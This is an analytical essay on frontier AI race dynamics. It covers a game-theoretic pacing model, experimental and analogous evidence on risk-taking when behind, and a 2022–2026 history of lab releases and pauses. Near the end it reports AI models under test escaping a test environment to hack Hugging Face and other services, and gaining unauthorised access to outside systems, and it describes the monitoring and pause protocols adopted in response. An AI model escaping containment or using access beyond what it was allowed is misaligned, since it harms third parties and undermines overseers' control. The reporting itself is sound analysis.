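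Anthropic's own trial waiting period is only 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much longer a delay a company will accept when a rule also binds its rivals.

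The changing ranking also gave critics a reason to doubt the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That fairly described Anthropic's commercial position, but OpenAI had retaken the capability lead on Epoch AI's index nine days before the September essay. Critics could therefore accuse Anthropic either of protecting a lead or of trying to hold back a company that had overtaken it. Neither suspicion shows that the proposal is wrong, but any developer that makes a similar one will face the same suspicions.

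### A model in which firms can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, so a firm at the threshold can stay there by developing at speed g.

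There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain unsafe until the threshold rises to their level.

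At each moment a firm earns e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be higher than α − β, so the model can't represent profits that forever grow faster than firms discount them.

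The effective hazard summarizes the danger in a single number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the real hazard, which may rise. The result depends on where this number falls relative to two cutoffs. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans, one for each firm, such that neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

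| Effective hazard | Is racing by both firms an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing together. Each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace. When the hazard is smaller than the difference between these rates, racing is worth more to both firms. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm loses by slowing down alone. Its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth in exchange for a period of safety.

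A "low" hazard in this model may still alarm people outside the firms. If racing added 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, the firms would refuse to pace at any effective hazard below about 5 per cent a year, because they count only their own lost profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

Pacing doesn't require both firms to slow down at once. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, which adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. The leader may wait for the follower, race for a while before waiting, or never wait, depending on the size of its lead and how far it is above the threshold. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both develop at speed g. If they are level but moderately above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up.

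If the firms are too far above the threshold, both race, because by waiting they would give up too much growth while the danger continued. Firms that race for too long before trying to pace can therefore lose the opportunity to do so.

### One example, worked through

The paper illustrates the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that puts the effective hazard at 0.9, between the two cutoffs.

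The paper's unit of time has no fixed length in years. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own racing raises its profit by about 20 per cent a year, while its rival's racing lowers it by about 10 per cent a year. On the same scale, racing from the threshold is as bad for the firms as a steady 9 per cent annual risk of disaster. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and ahead by 0.1, a lead equal to one year of progress at full speed. If it waits on the threshold, its rival catches up in two years. The table gives each firm's expected payoff per unit of its own initial profit. The leader's payoffs of 0.3448 and 0.3396 come from the paper, and the other values follow from its formulas.

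| What the firms do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader waits, then both race | 0.3396 | 0.4282 |
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |

Both firms prefer the outcome in the last row, but the leader can't bring it about alone. If its rival will race regardless, the leader gains a short period of safety by waiting but loses its lead, so it does better to race immediately.

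But the leader loses only 1.5 per cent by waiting for a rival that never slows down, and gains 7 per cent if the rival then paces. By these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17 per cent likely to reciprocate. The required chance would be higher if the effective hazard were closer to the lower cutoff, where pacing is less beneficial.

In the middle region, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Public promises could therefore matter there even if nobody can enforce them. Below the lower cutoff, a promise to pace would have no effect because both firms would rather race.

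The follower gains more than the leader from an agreement because it also catches up. The larger the lead, the less the leader wants to wait. With these numbers, once the leader is ahead by more than about 0.29, or nearly three years, it does better by racing forever than by starting to wait immediately. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead made the leader more careful, but only one team could win that race, whereas here the two firms can continue side by side. If an agreement is possible, a close race may be a good time to make one.

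Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms also help. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed. More safety funding therefore can't guarantee pacing.

Firms can also threaten to race. Each could pace as long as both always have, and race forever once either stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every level of capability. In another equilibrium, the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing, so changes of leader would be part of the agreement. This equilibrium requires r plus the hazard to be less than α, which isn't true in the example. It would also expose the public to risks that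 the firms had accepted for profit.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

An agreement is harder to keep if companies can't see what their rivals are building. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals learn about the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when its profits and dangers begin.

A firm that breaks the agreement can now race for a time L before its rival finds out. By then it has secretly gained a lead of L(1 − g). The rival may start racing in response, but both firms have the same top speed, so it can't close the gap. A longer delay increases both this lead and the temptation to cheat.

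In the middle region, if the hazard has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a certain delay. The hazard in the worked example has no ceiling, but the limit is simple to calculate for a constant hazard. With α, β, g and r unchanged and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61, or about six years if a unit is ten years. With a constant hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09, or less than 11 months. Delay therefore matters most when the hazard is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

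If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the danger. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even when each firm can see everything the other does. With any delay, racing by both firms is still an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, and mention embedded evaluators such as METR as a way to do it. This gives Amodei's first step a purpose beyond catching unsafe practices. But the information has to reach rivals soon enough for them to respond. If METR publishes a report on Anthropic's risks months later, with some capabilities redacted, OpenAI may not be able to tell whether Anthropic is keeping to an agreed speed. OpenAI would also have to reveal its progress, because Anthropic needs the same assurance.

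In the earlier models, races can be more dangerous when companies know each other's capabilities, but a company in those models can use the information only to decide how many corners to cut. Here, it can also use the information to enforce an agreement. Publishing capabilities without an agreement could still intensify a race.

The assumption that danger begins at deployment is doubtful. Amodei worries most about models that companies use internally to develop better ones. If an unreleased model could cause a disaster, a firm that cheated would face the danger before it earned anything, so it would have less reason to cheat. But a firm that cheated anyway would put everyone at risk sooner, while its rivals still believed the agreement was holding.

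### What two identical firms can't show

The model has two firms, and no others can enter. Both have the same top speed, so a follower can catch up with a leader that waits but can never overtake one that races. The model therefore covers a narrowing gap, but not the kind of release that has repeatedly put a follower in front since 2024.

Both firms also know where the safety threshold is and how fast it is rising. Real developers disagree about this. If OpenAI believed its latest model was still below the threshold and Anthropic believed the model was well above it, OpenAI could think it was keeping the agreement while Anthropic saw a violation. A law like the one Amodei proposes could settle which limit applies, though legislators might set it in the wrong place.

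In the model, the follower poses no danger until it reaches the threshold, however careless it is. This simplification is reasonable if the worst dangers come only from the most capable systems, but less so for weaker systems that criminals can misuse, especially open-weight ones.

### A third company or a new leader

An older paper offers a way to think about these missing cases. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat responsible development as a collective action problem: most companies might prefer a safer industry, but each has a reason to hurry. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely:

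- *High trust*: developers expect each other to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low exposure*: a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- *Shared downside*: they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Fudenberg and Koh's model contains versions of most of these factors. For example, the disaster is the shared downside, and a long deployment delay increases both exposure and advantage. The model's proofs don't cover a third company or a change of leader, so the rest of this section, which applies the factors to those cases, is argument rather than proof.

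Two developers that slow down together can both lose their places to a third company. How soon this could happen depends on how far behind the third company is. Moonshot was a little over four months behind the American frontier in July 2026. If the leaders paused completely and Moonshot continued at full speed, it would catch up in about four months. If they slowed to half speed, it would take about eight. A single delay of six weeks would leave them a lead of more than two months. These times would be longer if Moonshot's progress depended partly on distillation from the leaders' models, because slowing the frontier would then slow Moonshot too.

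The leaders can therefore slow down for some time without a more distant follower, but they need it to join them before it catches up. If it passes the threshold and keeps racing, the danger returns however carefully the others behave. InfoCom reports that Amodei made a similar point, saying that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. An agreement between today's leaders would need terms for admitting new members that those companies have a reason to accept.

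A third company also makes trust harder to build. Two companies have one relationship to maintain, three have three, and five have ten. After a violation, the others have to agree on who was responsible and how to respond. A company that wants to leave the agreement can also more easily use another company's conduct as an excuse.

However, the shared upside might increase. Suppose a third firm's progress reduced each rival's profit as much as the second firm's does. With α = 2 and β = 1, three racing firms would have no profit growth, because the other two firms' progress would cancel each firm's gains. By the same reasoning as before, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to zero, while the upper cutoff would stay at 1. Pacing would be worthwhile at any positive hazard, but an industry already racing would find it no easier to stop. If the new firm instead took customers from the same limited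 market without increasing the total harm from rivals, neither cutoff would change.

Frequent changes of leader make cooperation easier in some ways and harder in others. If a lead usually lasts only a few months, a company gains less by breaking an agreement to get one. A company that expects to be leader and follower in turn may also accept a rule that disadvantages whoever is ahead. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race with no finishing line, and that companies entering a market later sometimes do better than the first. A company that believes this has less reason to hurry or break an agreement than one that expects the next lead to be permanent.

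Once companies have an agreement, a sudden change of leader could damage trust. Suppose two developers have promised to slow down, and the follower releases a model that is clearly better than the leader's. The follower may have found a more efficient training method while keeping its promise, or secretly raced for six months. The leader can't tell which from benchmark scores alone. If the agreement is enforced by a threat to resume racing permanently after a violation, one mistaken accusation could end it. The agreement would be more likely to survive if evaluators could check how a company had trained its model, and if the response to a suspected violation were temporary.

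A company's restraint can also become much less useful when it loses the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable firm, so only the leader can lower the risk by waiting. A slower follower can even increase the risk, because it takes longer to catch up and so gives the leader less reason to wait for it. If Anthropic delays a release while OpenAI is ahead, the delay may set a good example or give researchers more time, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it wouldn't slow the frontier.

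## Do people and firms take more risks when they fall behind?

The formal models differ on who cuts corners when a gap narrows. Armstrong and colleagues expect the leader to become less careful, while Stafford and colleagues expect some followers to gamble while behind and stop once they catch up. Researchers can't test this directly on AI developers because they can't randomly assign them a rank, so the available evidence comes from a paid online game, role-playing exercises and records from other competitive fields.

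### A two-player race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

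Unsafe play also earned more points in every round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, while a player who had lost faced no setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent, and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Two Safe players therefore did much better than two Unsafe ones in the two riskier groups, but a player who always chose Safe was easy to exploit. In a nine-round race against such a player, a single Unsafe choice carried a setback risk of only 10 per cent, even in the riskiest group, and was enough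 to win the whole prize, just as the smallest advantage decides the race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses (published them before collecting their data), and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose it about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but found no significant relationship.

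The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because they had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In regressions that accounted for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

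The finding about falling behind is exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. They used 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. In their fullest model, players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. If a player had a 50 per cent chance of switching to Unsafe after the rival played Safe, that chance would be 65 per cent after the rival played Unsafe.

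The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26 per cent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43 per cent chance one step ahead and a 57 per cent chance one step behind. But the result is significant only if the model includes the player's first-round choice. Without it, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113).

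The effect of position also depends on the player's own last move. After an Unsafe move, players who were further ahead tended to choose Unsafe more often (interaction coefficient 0.466, p = 0.011). The table shows the summed coefficients for each combination of last moves.

| Last moves | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
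| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players chose Unsafe in 58 per cent of these decisions, so the first row can apply to only a minority of the decisions. In simpler models that estimate one effect of position for all four cases, being ahead doesn't significantly reduce Unsafe play. The paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is too strong for this evidence.

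Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers because Unsafe moves were the only way to gain on the other player. An outright winner had therefore always made more of them than the loser, so the difference isn't evidence that being ahead makes players reckless. The effect of position is also hard to isolate, because a player who likes Unsafe moves will get ahead and then keep making them. Controlling for the first-round choice partly corrects for this, but giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a better test.

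Even the evidence for a response to a rival's moves is weaker in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent retaliation may only reflect differences between aggressive and cautious pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled how simple strategies would spread if people copied the successful ones. Always playing Safe is never stable in this model, because a rival can play Unsafe once, copy the other player from then on, and win by half a step. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the stable strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. This is a reason to make restraint conditional on what rivals do. But payoffs have very little influence on behaviour in the version of the model that best fits the participants' choices, so the model is poor evidence that people reasoned this way.

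### Role-played AI races

Role-playing exercises give players many more choices than Safe and Unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. The game's designers had held 30 events with an earlier version by the time they published *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019).

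In the standard format, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI research capacity, and it can keep either decision secret. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

Company teams almost always raced when all research was public. They told governments that safety was important, but put most of their own research into capabilities. Some ignored safety until the end, and others tried to persuade governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever did.

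In quite a few of these games, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to stop it from finishing, for instance by breaking into its computer systems. The two-player experiment didn't allow such attacks. The runner-up was usually a government allied with one or more of its companies. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them.

These games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how likely each one is. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the results of players' improvised actions, and helped write the paper. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis depends on their memories. They also didn't measure whether teams behaved differently with a large lead than with a small one.

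The players were also unusual because, in 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. It is worrying that people so familiar with the risks never delayed deployment. But they had victory conditions to meet and nothing real to lose, and the game was about to end, whereas the head of a real company would have to live with the consequences.

### Weightlifters, airlines and vehicle testers

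Weightlifters announce each weight before they try to lift it, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete took from the result. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Their data contain 41,550 observations, one for each athlete at each stage of a competition. Athletes changed positions often during a competition, with an average gap of 6.4 places between an athlete's best and worst interim ranks.

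Athletes took more risk as they fell from first place to sixth, where they announced weights 1.8 kilograms heavier than in first. That difference is half the average increase from one stage to the next. Further down the ranking they took less risk, and below 17th place they took about as much as leaders did. Genakos and Pagliero point out that catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking, which would explain the decline. Stafford and colleagues predict a similar pattern for states that badly want to win, in which the most dangerous follower is fairly close behind the leader.

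Athletes were also at least 10 per cent more likely to complete a lift of a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure made the leaders perform worse. Pressure might similarly cause a leading company to make more mistakes, even if it did not intend to take more risk.

Not every contest shows this effect. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports a natural experiment with professional teams. The data didn't support the theoretical prediction that teams that were behind would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose, or the prediction that leaders would sabotage their rivals.

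A failed lift mostly harms the athlete's own result, but an airline that skimps on safety endangers its passengers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the relationship was stronger among smaller carriers. This doesn't prove that low profits caused the accidents, since poor management could cause both.

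A later study by Madsen, of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated pattern. According to Brigham Young University, the airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Airlines close to their goals were therefore the most dangerous, possibly because a small saving on safety could make the difference between meeting a goal and missing it.

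The two airline studies have conflicting results for firms in serious financial trouble, and they cover different periods. Madsen's result resembles the weightlifting result, where athletes took the most risk when a better position was still within reach. Both results suggest that a company just short of an important target could be more dangerous than one far behind.

Research on vehicle testing examines the number of rivals rather than their rank. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Drivers want their vehicles to pass, and the pollution harms other people, so competition rewarded facilities for illegal leniency.

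### How far this applies to AI developers

Taking risks doesn't always mean neglecting safety. A weightlifter takes a risk by announcing a heavier weight, and the closest equivalent for an AI developer may be an expensive training run with an untried method. A company that has fallen behind could take that risk without cutting any safety tests. In the experiment, players could go faster only by being Unsafe, so those who fell behind had no way to gamble on catching up without neglecting safety.

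The rewards for second place also differ. In the experiment, the winner received the whole prize, and in weightlifting, most of the rewards go to the top three. An AI company can do well commercially without having the most capable model, so it may have less reason to gamble after losing first place, unless it expects the next lead to be permanent.

Another limit of the experiment is that a setback hurt only the player who caused it. An AI company that wouldn't bear all the harm from an accident has more reason to take the risk than the players had. But AI companies have staff who may object, reputations to protect and laws to obey, unlike the anonymous players, who were competing for £2. It therefore isn't clear whether the danger is greater or smaller than the experiment suggests.

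Athletes and players also knew exactly where they stood. AI companies have only rough rankings, so they may react to what they or their investors believe about a rival, even when their actual position hasn't changed. The airline studies suggest looking at finances separately from capability, since a well-funded company that is behind on capability may feel less pressure than a leader that is short of money.

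The evidence from vehicle testing applies to AI developers to the extent that customers want fewer safeguards. A customer may leave a model that refuses too many requests for one that refuses fewer, even if some of those refusals protect other people. But the testing facilities are more like the outside evaluators that AI companies hire or invite than like the developers themselves. If several evaluators compete for access and the developers choose among them, a strict evaluator could lose access to a lenient one. A regulator could remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning the evaluators itself.

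## What have AI developers done after losing or gaining the lead?

Frontier developers have publicly lost and regained the lead since 2022, and some of their employees have described what happened to safety work at those times. The record is incomplete because journalists tend to hear about rushed tests only when an employee complains, and companies announce their own caution, so quiet decisions of either kind go unreported. Epoch AI's dates show that in some of the best-known cases of hurrying, the company was ahead rather than behind.

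### ChatGPT, Bard and the first Claude

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but hadn't turned it into a public chatbot. In December, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, according to CNBC. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and proposed a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

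Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tried Bard beforehand had called it a liar and asked the company not to launch it. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's AI governance group, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who judged a limited, experimental launch acceptable.

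Google's response to OpenAI's success is the clearest case of a company loosening its reviews after a rival pulled ahead, because Google apparently planned to do so. But Google's models may still have been as capable as OpenAI's. Google had lost the public's attention and feared losing search advertising, so the episode is better evidence of what companies do after losing the market lead than after losing the capability lead.

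Anthropic described the opposite choice in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The general release came on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

By this account, Anthropic held back while a release would have advanced the frontier, and stopped holding back once a release would no longer do so. This fits the idea that a lead allows a developer to be cautious, and that the developer stops being cautious when it loses the lead. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and a young company with few customers gave up less by waiting than Google or OpenAI would have.

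### Shorter tests and late paperwork

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

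OpenAI had the capability lead at the time, having retaken it from Anthropic five weeks earlier with GPT-4 Turbo. If competition caused the rush, OpenAI probably wanted to get ahead of a rival's upcoming announcement, a pressure that can affect a leader as much as a follower.

The reports from April 2025 fit the claim better, at least by date. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April. Five days before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its latest models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester had six months and said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

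Yet Google had been ahead for less than three weeks when the report appeared, and OpenAI had previewed o3 the previous December. The change from months to days happened over two years, and OpenAI led for about five-sixths of the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead was much smaller by the end of that period, so the narrowing gap is a more plausible cause of the change than the brief loss of first place.

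Google was slow to document Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had just given it the lead. It first released the model in late March without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the launch, Google published a short report that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called "very sparse". The report didn't mention Google's own safety framework.

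Because Google published the documentation late, outsiders couldn't check its tests during the weeks when the model was new and at the top of the rankings, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. The episode also doesn't suggest that taking the lead makes a company slow down, since Google was trying to get new models to users quickly both before and after it moved ahead.

Google regained the lead on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. On 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo that The Information and The Wall Street Journal obtained. He postponed work on advertising, on health and shopping agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, and able to answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees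 who had asked for more time to improve the model.

OpenAI's code red was clearly a response to losing rank, and the company reassigned staff within two weeks. As far as the reports show, it took them from other products. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 on the day of its release. The employees who wanted a delay wanted to improve the model, but it is unclear whether that meant making it safer. OpenAI also said it had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months. A company could finish a model in ten days only if it was nearly ready, so the memo probably affected the last few weeks of preparation more than the model itself.

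### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 days before GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it didn't plan a general release, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important systems could use it to repair their own software.

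The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, independently supported Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview. One of the Institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first search for weaknesses to complete control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

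OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It rated the model High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical in its safety framework, and relied on safeguards that block harmful requests. At the end of April, the Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step test, in two of ten attempts. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success isn't enough to rank the models.

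Those with access to Mythos Preview benefited from the head start. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. GPT-5.5 was also on sale by then, so Mythos Preview may account for only part of the rise. Disclosed vulnerabilities are also not always repaired.

Anthropic's caution lasted longer than its lead in this skill. After GPT-5.5 matched the result, Anthropic waited another 47 days before it offered the public a model of similar or greater ability, Claude Fable 5. The delay suggests that losing an advantage does not always end restraint quickly, but caution may not have been the only reason for waiting. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), an essay by the technology writer M.G. Siegler on the restraint that began with Mythos,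 lists other explanations. Companies may want to shut out competitors or reduce spending before selling shares, or they may lack the computing power to serve their best models to everyone.

The episode supports a modest version of the claim that a lead lets a company be more cautious. Anthropic could delay its release without losing customers to an equally capable public model, and it did. But it couldn't control how long the public went without such a model, and OpenAI ended that period by releasing GPT-5.5. When a company holds back a dangerous capability, defenders have at most until another company matches and releases it to prepare.

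### OpenAI stops some of its training

By July, OpenAI models still in testing had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume.

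A second concern arose within weeks, when OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) explains that a Critical model can find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws without human help, or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

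On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that product work and most research continued.

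OpenAI also spent more on safety. It had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, leaving out some training and testing in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at or above a certain capability level. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent.

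Anthropic, which then led Epoch AI's public capability index and was ahead of OpenAI on the unconfirmed revenue figures, took a different position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that on 14 August Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after the models were mistakenly left connected to the internet. By the end of the month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two companies therefore differed less in practice than their mid-August statements suggested.

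OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, its first model to do so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same day, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called them the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work.

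Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and retook the capability lead. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best. A limited group of organisations received it first, with paying users to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

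OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical. The published documents don't show whether that was long enough to build adequate protections or whether a rival's new model made further delay unattractive. The change of leader didn't bring a return to fully open access. In August Altman had said it wasn't a good strategy to keep powerful models for a chosen few, yet in September OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous functions much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos.

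### A second pause and a cancelled model

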